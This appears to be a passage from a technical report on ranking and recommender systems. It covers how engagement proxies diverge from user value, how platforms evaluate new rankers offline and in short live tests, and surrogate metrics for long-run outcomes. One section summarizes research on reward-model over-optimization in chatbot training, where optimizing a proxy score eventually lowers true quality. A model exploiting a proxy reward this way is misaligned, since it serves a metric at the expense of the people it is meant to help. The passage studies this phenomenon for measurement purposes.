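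In the Facebook holdout described earlier, removing most quality terms raised activity at first but lowered it after two years. Turning off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist to show advertisements) had the biggest effect. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later loss, so it could have been large or barely detectable. Because a company keeps changing its ranker while the experiment runs, a holdout this long may also end up comparing something different from what it compared at the start.

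YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos. The change reduced watch time at first but later increased it, so a company that decided at three weeks would have cancelled it.

Facebook saw the same pattern with notifications, over a longer period. It sent a random group of users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users at first spent less time on Facebook, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. According to the team's account, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the team had expected satisfied users to use Facebook more, and kept the test running for a year to find out. The team recommends sending notifications that a model predicts users would rate five out of five in a survey. This is the clearest case in which a satisfaction measure predicted long-run use better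 than early use did, although the company hasn't said how much use rose.

All three patterns may occur because people are slow to learn how valuable a product is. A notification brings someone back today whether or not it is useful, but after fifty useless ones, that person may stop opening them. The early result measures the first response, while the later one also includes the effect of what people have learned.

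In a test on its search engine, Bing, Microsoft deliberately made results less relevant for some users. They spent more effort rewording their queries to complete the same task, which in the first days would have looked like engagement. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results, yet queries per user and revenue per user both rose. People search again when they can't find what they need, and ads look more attractive next to poor results. A team that judged the experiment by either metric would have launched the version with the bug.

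The bug shows a different failure from Facebook's notifications. The notification team measured what it cared about, which was use, but not for long enough. Queries per user were the wrong metric for search quality, so a longer test would have helped only if the search team had also looked at something else, such as how often people returned.

### The most popular posts

In a Facebook survey, users more often called the platform's highest-reach posts "bad for the world", and Cunningham and colleagues give other evidence consistent with this. In 2019, Facebook found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under its internal scoring system. In 2021 and 2022, Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts. The Integrity Institute found that 60% to 80% of them failed at least one basic check, for example because they broke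 Facebook's rules or came from an anonymous account that reposted other people's material.

Twenty posts are a tiny and extreme sample, and a funny video copied from someone else can still please millions of people.

In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. In an earlier 15-day test, it had ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a question about whether a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

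### What happens without engagement ranking?

In every public experiment, people used a platform less without engagement ranking, though they might be expected to use it more if the ranking served them badly. Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and they spent 3% less time on the platform after ten days, with the figure still falling when the test ended. Researchers working with Meta ran a longer test during the 2020 American election, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

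Several platforms at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that they had run such experiments for months or years, and that retention was also substantially lower. Unlike the people who got fewer notifications, the people without ranking didn't come to appreciate the change. This is strong evidence that ranked feeds raise retention, but weaker evidence that ranking by predicted engagement does, because the ranked feeds also included quality terms and many other adjustments.

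An independent experiment on X found smaller effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). Switching users the other way lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

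Neither switch significantly affected well-being. This could mean that the extra engagement was worth little to people, or that seven weeks was too short to affect their life satisfaction.

Switching the algorithm on also moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after it was off. Switching people to a chronological feed therefore doesn't remove all of the algorithm's effects.

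Chronological feeds can also contain worse material. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and the share of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher in Twitter's chronological group. Much of this difference may come from the quality terms in the ranked feeds. People in Twitter's chronological group still saw about a third fewer abusive tweets in total, because they saw 38% fewer tweets overall.

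People with the ranked timeline saw about 60% more tweets than people without it, yet participants in the audit wanted to see the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more. The two figures come from different years and different users, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a very large gain in engagement can come with a very small gain in how much people say they want what they see.

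### How can reversals be well documented and still rare?

Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues reported in August 2026 didn't consider reversals over time a common problem and had seen them mainly in three areas.

- Changes to signals of content quality or relevance, as in the Facebook, YouTube and Bing cases.
- Heavy monetization in games, where higher revenue now drives away players who would have paid later.
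- Pricing, where Airbnb has found that the number of days before a stay can reverse the result of a test. A pricing tool that asks a lot early and cuts the price later could look bad in a two-week test that ends before the late bookings arrive.

Good evidence supports their view. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Netflix's launch decisions after two weeks agreed with those after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Google has found that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same direction. The direction tends to hold even when the size of the effect changes a lot. When Pinterest tested badges, they raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, so the early figure was almost three times the later one but still supported the right decision.

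Part of the explanation is that most tests have nothing to do with content quality. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tests a year, of which 500 change how it treats quality. If 10% of those reverse and 0.5% of the others do, there are about 98 reversals, or 1% of all tests. An experienced analyst would rightly call reversals rare, but a team that wants to remove its clickbait terms would still face a 10% chance of one.

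The known reversals also took a long time to appear. YouTube's took between three weeks and three months. Facebook's notification test ran for a year, and its holdout ran for two years. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Netflix's comparison stopped at two months, so its high rate of agreement doesn't rule out a reversal after a year.

Microsoft's criterion is also strict, because it requires both the early and the late effect to be statistically significant, and most effects are small. If a test has a 50% chance of detecting a real early gain and an independent 20% chance of detecting the real later loss, only one true reversal in ten will meet the criterion. The absence of such cases is therefore reassuring about large reversals, but much less so about small ones.

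The most important reason is that these comparisons cover only business outcomes, such as use and revenue. They show whether use in the second week predicts use in the second month. Suppose a new ranker makes people open an app five more times a day out of habit, but they rate what they see lower than before. If the habit lasts, the early and late results will agree, and the company will count the test as evidence that its metrics work. The political tweets in the Twitter audit may be an example, since the ranked timeline raises use but people wanted its political tweets less.

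Companies have an incentive to look beyond engagement, but only as far as retention. The essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023) says that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for more daily active users. If that is right, companies will try to correct gaps that eventually drive users away, but they have much less reason to correct those that users tolerate indefinitely.

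### Which results become public?

Workshop participants thought the public literature overstates reversals because they are more interesting than tests in which the second month looked like the second week. They are probably right, since the same few reversals appear repeatedly. Both workshop papers, for example, cite the Facebook holdout and the YouTube demotion.

Reversals also go unreported because companies decide which of their own experiments to publish. Much of what the public knows about Facebook comes from leaked documents and court cases. Meta published the notification test, which turned out well for both users and the company. It would have had little reason to publish a test in which use kept rising while users became less satisfied.

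Many reversals also go unobserved. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large, especially if it is clearly bad. Those teams would miss a case like YouTube's, where an early loss turns into a gain. If an early result is good, the company launches the change to everyone, and unless it keeps a holdout, it has no comparison group to detect a later loss. Long holdouts take a lot of engineering work, so companies mostly reserve them for their most important changes.

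Academic work has its own bias towards striking results, but the main audits are better protected against it than most studies. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, and all their significant results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Prominent journals have also published null results, including the finding that chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram didn't detectably change political attitudes.

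Nobody has counted how often effects reverse across a representative set of long tests, and Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem. On present evidence, reversals in usage are probably rare across all product changes but considerably more common among changes to content quality. It is much harder to say how often usage diverges from users' considered judgement, because platforms seldom publish both for the same test.

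### The cases side by side

| Case | Engagement or early result | Value or later result | Kind of value measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit, 2023: engagement-ranked against chronological | More time spent, in Twitter's own tests | Wanting to see such tweets: +0.06 SD overall, −0.18 SD for political ones | Considered judgement |
| X audit, 2024: posts the algorithm promotes | Not measured | Correlation of −0.15 with users' own values | Match with what people care about in life |
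| Facebook: most quality terms removed | Items viewed +0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years | Continued use |
| YouTube: tabloid-style videos demoted | Watch time −0.5% after three weeks | Recovered and growing after three months | Continued use |
| Facebook: fewer notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year | Continued use |
| Bing: results made worse on purpose | More effort spent on rewording queries | Fewer return visits | Continued use |
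| Bing: results made worse by a bug | More queries and revenue per user | Very poor results | Search quality |
| Facebook: top 1–2% of posts by reach | Very high reach | More "bad for the world" answers than average | Users' view of a post's effect on the world |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: chronological feed for three months | Time spent −20% and −10% | Share of posts from untrustworthy sources +70% and +20% | Source quality |
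| Twitter, since 2016: chronological feed | 38% fewer tweets seen a day | Share of marginally abusive tweets +8% | Content quality |
| X, 2023: algorithm switched on for seven weeks | Engagement +0.14 SD | No significant change | Well-being |

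## What can be estimated before any user sees the new ranker?

### Reweighting the logs

A team can estimate how users would respond to a candidate ranker by reusing their responses to the current one. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where a "policy" is any rule that decides what to show. Each time the current ranker shows an item, the software logs its probability of choosing that item. An analyst later calculates the probability that the candidate would have chosen it for the same user at the same moment, then divides this by the logged probability to get the impression's weight, w. If the candidate would be twice as likely to show a post, the user's response to it counts twice.

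Let yᵢ be the response to impression i, such as a click or a survey answer, and n the number of impressions. There are two standard estimates of the candidate's average response:

Inverse-propensity estimate: (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ

Self-normalized estimate: Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here are four invented impressions.

| Post | Probability, current ranker | Probability, candidate | Weight | Clicked | Survey answer (1–5) |
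|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | Yes | 5 |
| C | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | No | 3 |
| D | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | No | 3 |

The estimates come out as follows.

| | Current ranker | Candidate, inverse propensity | Candidate, self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 50% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Average survey answer | 3.25 | 3.13 | 2.78 |

Under both estimates, clicks rise and survey value falls. Survey value falls because the candidate shifts exposure from post B, which the viewer clicked and loved, to post A, which the viewer clicked and regretted. This happens even though clicks look like a reasonable proxy in this log, where clicked posts average 3.5 on the survey and the others average 3.

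The two estimates differ because the weights average 1.125 here, while over a large log they would average 1. This makes the inverse-propensity estimate 12.5% too high, whatever the viewers answer. If all four had answered 5, the candidate's estimate would be 5.6 on a five-point scale. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this error but adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

A third estimator, β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − β), subtracts a baseline β from each response before weighting it, then adds β back. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, with the best β, this estimator is at least as accurate as self-normalizing once the log is large enough. The difference can be negligible when the two rankers are similar, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalizing a convenient default for very small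 samples.

### How much of the data is left

The analyst can use the same weights to calculate the proxy gain g and the divergence c, the inputs to the earlier range other than r. After the weights are rescaled to average 1, w is the exposure ratio L from that range. In the example, g is 0.11 and c is 0.33.

Uneven weights make an estimate noisier because a few responses dominate it. If the noise in the responses is unrelated to the weights, n logged responses give about as precise an estimate as n/(1 + c) responses collected under the candidate itself. The four impressions above are therefore equivalent to three. The effective sample size is 80% of the logged sample when c = 0.25, but only 3% for the drastic cut in the earlier bait example, where c is about 31.

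The difference between the two rankers is easier to estimate than the candidate's average, because most of the noise is common to both. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(c/n) standard deviations. With n = 10,000 survey answers and c = 0.25, it is about 0.005 standard deviations, small enough to detect almost any difference a team would care about.

These calculations treat each impression separately, but users see lists. If an analyst treats a list of ten posts as a single choice, the weights of the ten slots multiply. If c is 0.25 in each slot and the slots are independent, 1 + c for the whole list is 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3, and the effective sample size is only 11% of the data.

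The usual remedy is to cap the weights, for example by counting any weight above 100 as 100. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) examined this on a product recommender at the advertising company Criteo. Detecting a 1% change required a cap below 100 to keep the estimate steady enough, but a cap above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

An analyst can instead weight each slot separately, which assumes that the response to a post doesn't depend on the posts around it. That may be roughly true of clicks, but it is more doubtful for value, since a viewer who enjoys one clip about a celebrity trial may resent the fifth in a row.

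### Items the current ranker never shows

Like the earlier range, reweighting fails for items that the current ranker never shows, which is a common problem. If a ranker always puts the highest-scoring post first, that post appears there with probability 1 and every other post with probability 0, so the ranker produces no usable weights.

Very small probabilities are almost as bad. If the current ranker had a 1% chance of showing an item and the candidate would always show it, an inverse-propensity estimate counts one click as 100. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a case where this makes the estimated click rate 10,000%, and concludes that such methods aren't viable in production. Self-normalizing would keep the rate below 100%, but the estimate would still depend on a handful of impressions.

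A small randomized slice of traffic helps with both problems. On perhaps 1% of page loads, the software fills one slot with a post drawn at random from the candidates. Every post then has a known chance of appearing, and surveys in the slice can measure r among posts the current ranker would have hidden.

The slice has to draw from fairly few posts to be useful. Suppose it covers a million showings and draws evenly from 1,000 posts. It would then show the candidate ranker's first choice about 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate a click rate. But Kuaishou gets less than one survey answer per 10,000 views, and at that rate those 1,000 showings would probably produce none. If the slice drew evenly from only 50 posts that included the candidate's first choice, it would show that choice about 20,000 times. If the platform asked a question after each of those showings and users answered 2%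 of them, it would get about 400 answers.

Randomization makes some feeds slightly worse because users in the slice see posts that the current ranker would have rejected. It also covers only posts that enter the random draw, so it misses any that only the candidate ranker would have retrieved.

### Blind panels

A panel can judge items that no ranker has shown. The team generates the lists that the two rankers would give the same person at the same moment, and asks that person to judge both. To keep the test blind, the screen shouldn't identify the rankers, and software should randomly choose which list goes on the left. If each list has ten posts and six appear in both, the four posts unique to each list are the informative ones.

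People can rate items one at a time in a shuffled pool instead of comparing whole lists. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, use such ratings from 51 users of the film site MovieLens, who said how interested they were in watching films that several algorithms had recommended. Pooling saves effort because one rating of a film counts for every algorithm that chose it. But unlike a side-by-side comparison, it can't show whether a list is tiresome as a whole.

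Panels need to be larger than many teams expect. Let d be the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of answers needed for each ranker is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.05, that is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,270 answers per ranker. A difference this small is realistic, since the Twitter audit found a difference of only 0.06 between the ranked and chronological timelines. A panel with 500 answers per ranker can reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 or more.

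The formula assumes independent answers from two separate groups. If the same people judge both lists and their two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 3,140 people are enough. Asking each person for many ratings helps less, because someone who rates one post generously tends to rate the next one generously too. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, then 10,000 ratings from 1,000 people who rate ten posts each give about as much information as 3,600 independent answers.

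Reweighting needs far fewer survey answers when the rankers are similar. With c = 0.25, about 780 existing answers would be enough to detect the same difference of 0.05. It therefore makes sense to use the logs for the items they cover well and reserve the panel for the rest.

### Raising the proxy's weight in steps

In an over-optimization sweep, the team builds a series of rankers that give the proxy more and more weight, measures the value of what each would show, and finds the point where value starts to fall. Testing a single version of the candidate shows whether that version is better, but not how close it is to that point.

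In the bait example, the current ranker shows all items equally often, and 1% of them are bait. Each step multiplies an item's exposure by e^(λP), where P is the item's proxy score and λ is the extra weight on the proxy.

| Extra weight λ | Average proxy | Share of bait shown | Average value | What 10,000 logged answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1% | −0.02 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 2% | 0.08 | 9,280 |
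| 0.5 | 0.63 | 4% | 0.15 | 7,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.01 | 9% | 0.17 | 3,550 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 17% | 0.08 | 1,040 |
| 1.5 | 2.93 | 48% | −0.56 | 46 |

(Value peaks lower than it did with the earlier cut-offs, because this rule gives the most exposure to the highest-scoring items, many of which are bait.)

The proxy rises at every step, but value peaks near λ = 0.7. The logs contain too little data beyond about that point, so the last steps need a panel or a randomized slice. No team could locate the peak exactly, because a panel would need about 70,000 answers per step to distinguish the value at 0.5 from the value at 0.75. The curve is nearly flat there, so a team that stops at 0.5 gives up almost no value, and it shows half as much bait.

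The first careful measurements of such curves came from chatbot training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimized a chatbot's answers to score well on the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

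One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far behaviour has moved from where it started. For small changes, this divergence is about half of c. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so a team could in principle estimate α and β from the mild steps and predict the peak before reaching it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit up to n = 60,000. A feed may not follow the same curve, because the curve's shape depends on how much bait there is and how high it scores.

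The turning point also depends on the optimization method. In the same study, reinforcement learning moved much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did, both before the peak and after it. So if a team finds a safe amount of change by adjusting one weight, that amount doesn't carry over to a ranker retrained on the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the turning point depends on the amount of human feedback. In their theory, if a proxy is trained on M comparisons, the safe divergence grows only with the logarithm of M, and the best achievable gain with the square root of that logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by roughly 40%. They tested this range with a large reward model in place of people, choosing from up to 8,192 answers at a time. The predicted curve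 explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gains, but for their smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

If this also holds for recommenders, a platform that collects ten times as many survey answers can optimize somewhat harder against its satisfaction model, but not ten times harder. The result applies only to proxies trained on people's judgements. More click data makes click predictions more accurate, but it doesn't make clicks a better measure of value.

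### Planted bait and user groups

A sweep can find only the bait already in the catalogue, so a team can also add bait to an offline copy of the system. It might collect 100 items that reviewers agree are bait, such as a video whose title promises a fight that never happens, and add them to the posts to be ranked. If the current ranker puts 10 of them on the first page and the new ranker puts 25 there, the difference is probably not due to chance, and the team can look for the term in the ranking score that caused it.

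A variation is to change only the titles of good articles, so that any rise in rank must come from the title. New items have no click history, so the team also has to invent one, such as many clicks followed by short visits. Otherwise the test may measure only how the ranker treats unfamiliar items.

Planted bait gives a rough idea of how creators might respond to the launch. Earlier, raising the share of bait from 1% to 2% turned a gain in value into a loss. A team can repeat its offline estimate with two, five and ten times as much bait to see how much the result depends on creators behaving as they do now. But the test covers only tricks the team has thought of, and creators have more time and more reason to invent new ones.

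Teams should also break results down by user group. Suppose value rises by 0.03 standard deviations for 90% of users and falls by 0.2 for teenagers, who make up the other 10%. The average still rises by 0.007. However, a team that checks 20 groups will find about one significant difference by chance, so it should choose a few groups in advance. Each group also needs its own full-sized sample.

Differences between user groups can even make a better ranker look worse than the current one. In an example from Gilotte and colleagues, registered customers are 10% of the audience and bring in 10 units each, while other visitors bring in 1. A new ranker raises the value per registered customer to 12 and changes nothing for the others, so the true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But it changes what registered customers see so much that the cap removes 30% of their weight, and the self-normalized estimate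 is 1.8. Because this is below the current 1.9, the team would reject an improvement. Estimating each group separately and then combining the results avoids the error.

### How well do offline results predict live ones?

Gilotte and colleagues compared offline estimates with the results of 39 live tests at Criteo, using a measure based on clicks.

| Estimator, with weights capped at 100 | Correlation with live result | Real gains it missed | Predicted gains that were real |
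|---|---|---|---|
| Capped only | −0.15 | 64% | 28% |
| Self-normalized | 0.24 | 33% | 47% |
| Self-normalized within groups | 0.36 | 28% | 53% |
| Self-normalized for each context | 0.49 | 16% | 56% |

The best estimator is useful for screening, but nearly half of the gains it predicted didn't appear in the live test. Gilotte and colleagues consider missed gains the worse error, because a false alarm wastes only the time spent on a live test, while a missed improvement never reaches users. That reasoning holds only if the live test measures something besides clicks.

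A simpler and more common method hides some of each user's past choices and checks whether a recommender can predict them. Parajuli and colleagues tested whether this method ranks recommenders in the same order as far more complete feedback does. They trained 97 versions on MovieLens data and compared them on the interest ratings from the 51 users. For lists of 100 films, the best set-up had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.43, meaning it put about 71% of pairs of recommenders in the right order. For lists of ten, the best correlation was 0.29. The recommender that did best on the users' own ratings ranked no higher than 23rd in any set-up.

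On KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos from Kuaishou, the order was largely inverted, with every correlation negative, from −0.17 to −0.59. The fuller feedback came from 1,411 users who had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. But it consisted of how much of each video they watched, so the result is about predicting completion rate, not value. Parajuli and colleagues point out that their KuaiRec test ignored the order of events, which may have contributed to the inversion. The study gives strong reason not to choose a ranker by hidden past choices alone, but it didn't test reweighting.

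The best offline metric also depends on which live outcome it is meant to predict. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a large experiment at the online retailer OTTO. A new metric called OD@20 predicted how often a click led to a purchase. OD@20 multiplied by recall (the share of a user's actual choices that appear among the top 20 recommendations) was a better predictor of the number of units sold. A platform could likewise test several rankers live, measure satisfaction with each, and look for offline metrics that predict its survey answers.

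### Simulated users

Language models can now simulate users. The model is given a person's history, a description of their tastes and a page of recommendations, and it predicts what the person would do next. This lets a team run thousands of simulated users overnight without exposing anyone to a bad feed.

Imitating individual actions is still difficult. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports that in tests on shopping sessions, general-purpose models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 matched the real user's next action 8% to 22% of the time, while a model trained for the task matched it 53% of the time. A simulator can be wrong about individuals and still be right on average, so the more relevant test is whether it predicts the results of live experiments. The paper also includes this test, using 55 past experiments from a food recommendation platform, but the simulator was meant to predict the number of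 pages people visited, which is another engagement metric.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user an invented daily schedule, with a place, a mood and a budget, because the same person wants different things on a lunch break and before a holiday. The simulated users had to identify which films their human counterparts had interacted with. Their accuracy was 82% when half the films qualified and 71% when one in ten did. In the harder test, answering "no" every time would have been 90% accurate. The paper also reports that the simulated users seem humanlike, but that rating came from another language model.

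Most simulators also leave out visual features that clickbait exploits, such as thumbnails. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) points out that they usually present items as text, while real users see an interface. Text-only simulators therefore can't estimate how often users would click because of a misleading thumbnail.

Another approach is to have a language model compare two lists on a user's behalf. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) does this by assuming that people prefer items similar in meaning to those they have favored before. It presents the method as a way to discard weak candidates early, with the final decision still based on a live experiment. That limit is sensible for all simulated users for now. The assumption also favors rankers that give people more of the same, so the method is poorly suited to detecting whether they are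 tired of it.

None of these simulation papers checks its predictions against live survey answers. Until someone does, a simulated user's "liking" a feed is evidence of what people would click, but only weak evidence of what they would be glad to have seen.

### What offline tests miss

Parajuli and colleagues note that even complete and unbiased offline data may miss the effects of the interface, feedback loops and long-term satisfaction. Such data also can't show which new tricks the candidate ranker will make profitable for creators, or how quickly those tricks will spread.

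After launch, the new ranker will train on responses to its own choices. If it shows slightly more football to people who once clicked on a match, they will click on more football, and the next version will predict more interest in football from them. Replaying last month's log can estimate only the first round of this loop.

Habits take even longer to form. A panellist can say whether tonight's list is better than the alternative, but can't report on a habit that might form after a month of such lists.

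## What can a short live experiment show about long-run value?

A live test can measure whether people come back, which logs and panels can't. But most tests last two weeks or less, while companies judge their success over quarters or years. Many companies use the term "north star" for the long-run metric they want to raise, which is often retention. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as using seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users after six months.

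Participants in their workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of the long-run effect and a two-week test about 28%. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. By the sample-size formula in the previous chapter, a team would need about 3.9 million users in each group to detect an effect of 0.002 standard deviations on retention.

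Teams therefore rely on surrogates, which are short-run metrics that predict the long-run effect. The simplest is an autosurrogate, the short-run value of the north star metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Workshop participants found it hard to beat, except in some cases. For example, monthly active users has no obvious equivalent in a one-week test, and a travel site gets too few bookings in a week to learn much from them.

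Most published results on surrogates concern use or viewing. The same methods would work for an outcome closer to user value, such as survey answers six months later, but a company would have to collect those answers first.

### Building a surrogate index

A surrogate can also combine several short-run metrics. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to weight them using older data that include the long-run outcome.

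1. Fit a model to past users that predicts their long-run outcome from their short-run behaviour and from what the company knew about them beforehand.
2. Use the model to predict the long-run outcome of every user in the new test.
3. Subtract the average prediction for users without the change from the average for users with it.

Suppose that in past data, each extra active day in a week is associated with 2 extra active days in the sixth month afterward, and each extra saved item with 0.3. If a new ranker adds 0.03 active days and 0.1 saved items per user in its first week, the index predicts 2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09 extra active days per user in month six.

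This prediction is right on average under three assumptions.

- Unconfoundedness means that who gets the change is unrelated to how users would have behaved anyway, once the analyst accounts for known differences between them. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy means that among users with the same characteristics and the same short-run behaviour, those with and without the change will have the same long-run outcomes. The whole effect has to pass through the metrics in the index. Statisticians call this the Prentice criterion, after a 1989 paper on clinical trials by R. L. Prentice.
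- Comparability means that a given pattern of short-run behaviour predicts the same long-run outcome in the new test as it did in the past data.

Athey and colleagues prove that these data aren't enough to test the assumptions, because the past data don't record who got the change and the new test doesn't yet have the long-run outcome. The only way to check an index is to wait for some long-run outcomes and compare them with its predictions.

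Athey and colleagues tested their index, which predicts a long-run outcome from short-run ones, on a job-training experiment at four California sites with nine years of results. They fitted the index to three sites and used it to predict the long-run effect at the fourth, Riverside, without using Riverside's later outcomes. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the actual nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate. This is encouraging, but early employment predicts later employment unusually well. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have passed such checks for particular kinds of program.

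Unlike job training, a ranking change also doesn't end. Two users, one with the new ranker and one with the old, may behave identically in the first week and then see different feeds for the next five months. The surrogacy assumption fails in that case, because the ranker continues to affect them after the period the index covers. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* addresses this by including the assignment itself in the model, along with user attributes and short-run metrics. It reports better results than existing methods in two WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users.

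### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a change improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. Cancer researchers often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival because it responds sooner. Suppose 20% of patients whose tumours shrink die within two years, compared with 40% of the others. The standard treatment shrinks tumours in 30% of patients, so 34% of all patients die. A new drug shrinks tumours in 50%, and tumour shrinkage alone would suggest that deaths will fall to 30%. But the drug also causes fatal heart damage in 7% of patients, all of whom would otherwise have survived, so deaths rise to 37%.

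Tumour size was related to survival, but it failed as a surrogate because the drug also affected survival by damaging the heart, which tumour size doesn't measure. Adding a measure of heart damage to the index could have revealed the problem. Similarly, in Facebook's test without clickbait terms, users' activity after one month didn't reflect whatever later made them less active.

### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

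A surrogate that is right on average can still be too noisy to use. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine both concerns in a single number, proxy quality. It is the correlation, across many tests, between the effect a team measures on the proxy and the true effect on the north star:

Proxy quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation, across product changes, between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star. The signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests, and the noise is the variance that chance adds to each measurement. The r of earlier chapters is a correlation across items, so ρ can be high when r is low, or the reverse.

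The number of active days might be closely aligned with the north star metric but noisy, while clicks might be less aligned but much more precise.

| | True correlation ρ | Noise/signal | Proxy quality | Proxy quality with ten times the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Metric B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

B is the better proxy in the smaller test, and A is better in the larger one. Ten times as many users cut the noise to a tenth. This helps A far more because noise was its main weakness. A becomes the better proxy once the test has about 2.8 times the original number of users, so a company that picks one launch metric for all its tests will use the wrong one for some of them.

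Tripuraneni and colleagues extend this to weighted averages of several metrics. Finding the best weights is the same problem as choosing investments with the highest return for their risk. Two metrics that nearly always move together don't both get a large weight, just as an investor wouldn't put everything into two similar shares.

### Noise that looks like agreement

The formula requires ρ, the correlation between true effects. The correlation between measured effects in past tests can be a badly wrong estimate of ρ, because chance differences between the groups can move both metrics in the same direction. For example, if the group with the new ranker happens to contain slightly more heavy users, it will have more clicks and more return visits, and the clicks will appear to have predicted the visits.

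Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated tests in which the true effects on two metrics have a correlation of 0.2. The noise has twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7 between the metrics. If the true effects on each metric have a variance of 1, the measured effects have a covariance of 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.6 and a variance of 1 + 2 = 3, so the measured correlation is 1.6/3, or about 0.53.

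They describe the example as exaggerated, but in their real tests many proxies had noise correlations with the long-run outcome of about 0.6. A team can check for this problem by running placebo tests on data from old tests. It randomly reshuffles which users count as having received the change, so that no true effects remain. Any correlation between metrics across these placebo tests comes entirely from noise.

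Larger tests reduce the problem. With ten times as many users, the measured correlation in the example would fall to 0.28. Statistical corrections can also help.

A hierarchical model treats each measured effect as a true effect plus noise. The variation among users within a test shows the noise's size and correlation, so the model can in effect subtract it. In the example, this gives (1.6 − 1.4)/(3 − 2) = 0.2, the true correlation. The version by Tripuraneni and colleagues assumes both true effects and noise follow bell curves. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects* (2024), from Netflix, presents other estimators that correct for the noise.

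Experiment splitting randomly divides the users in each test into two halves. The analyst measures the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the north star in the other. Because the halves contain different people, their noise is unrelated, and the covariance between the two measurements is on average the true value, 0.2 in this example. For each metric, the covariance between its effects in the two halves estimates the variance of its true effects. Both variances are 1 here, so the correlation is also 0.2. Halving the sample doubles the noise variance of each measurement, so the method needs many tests.

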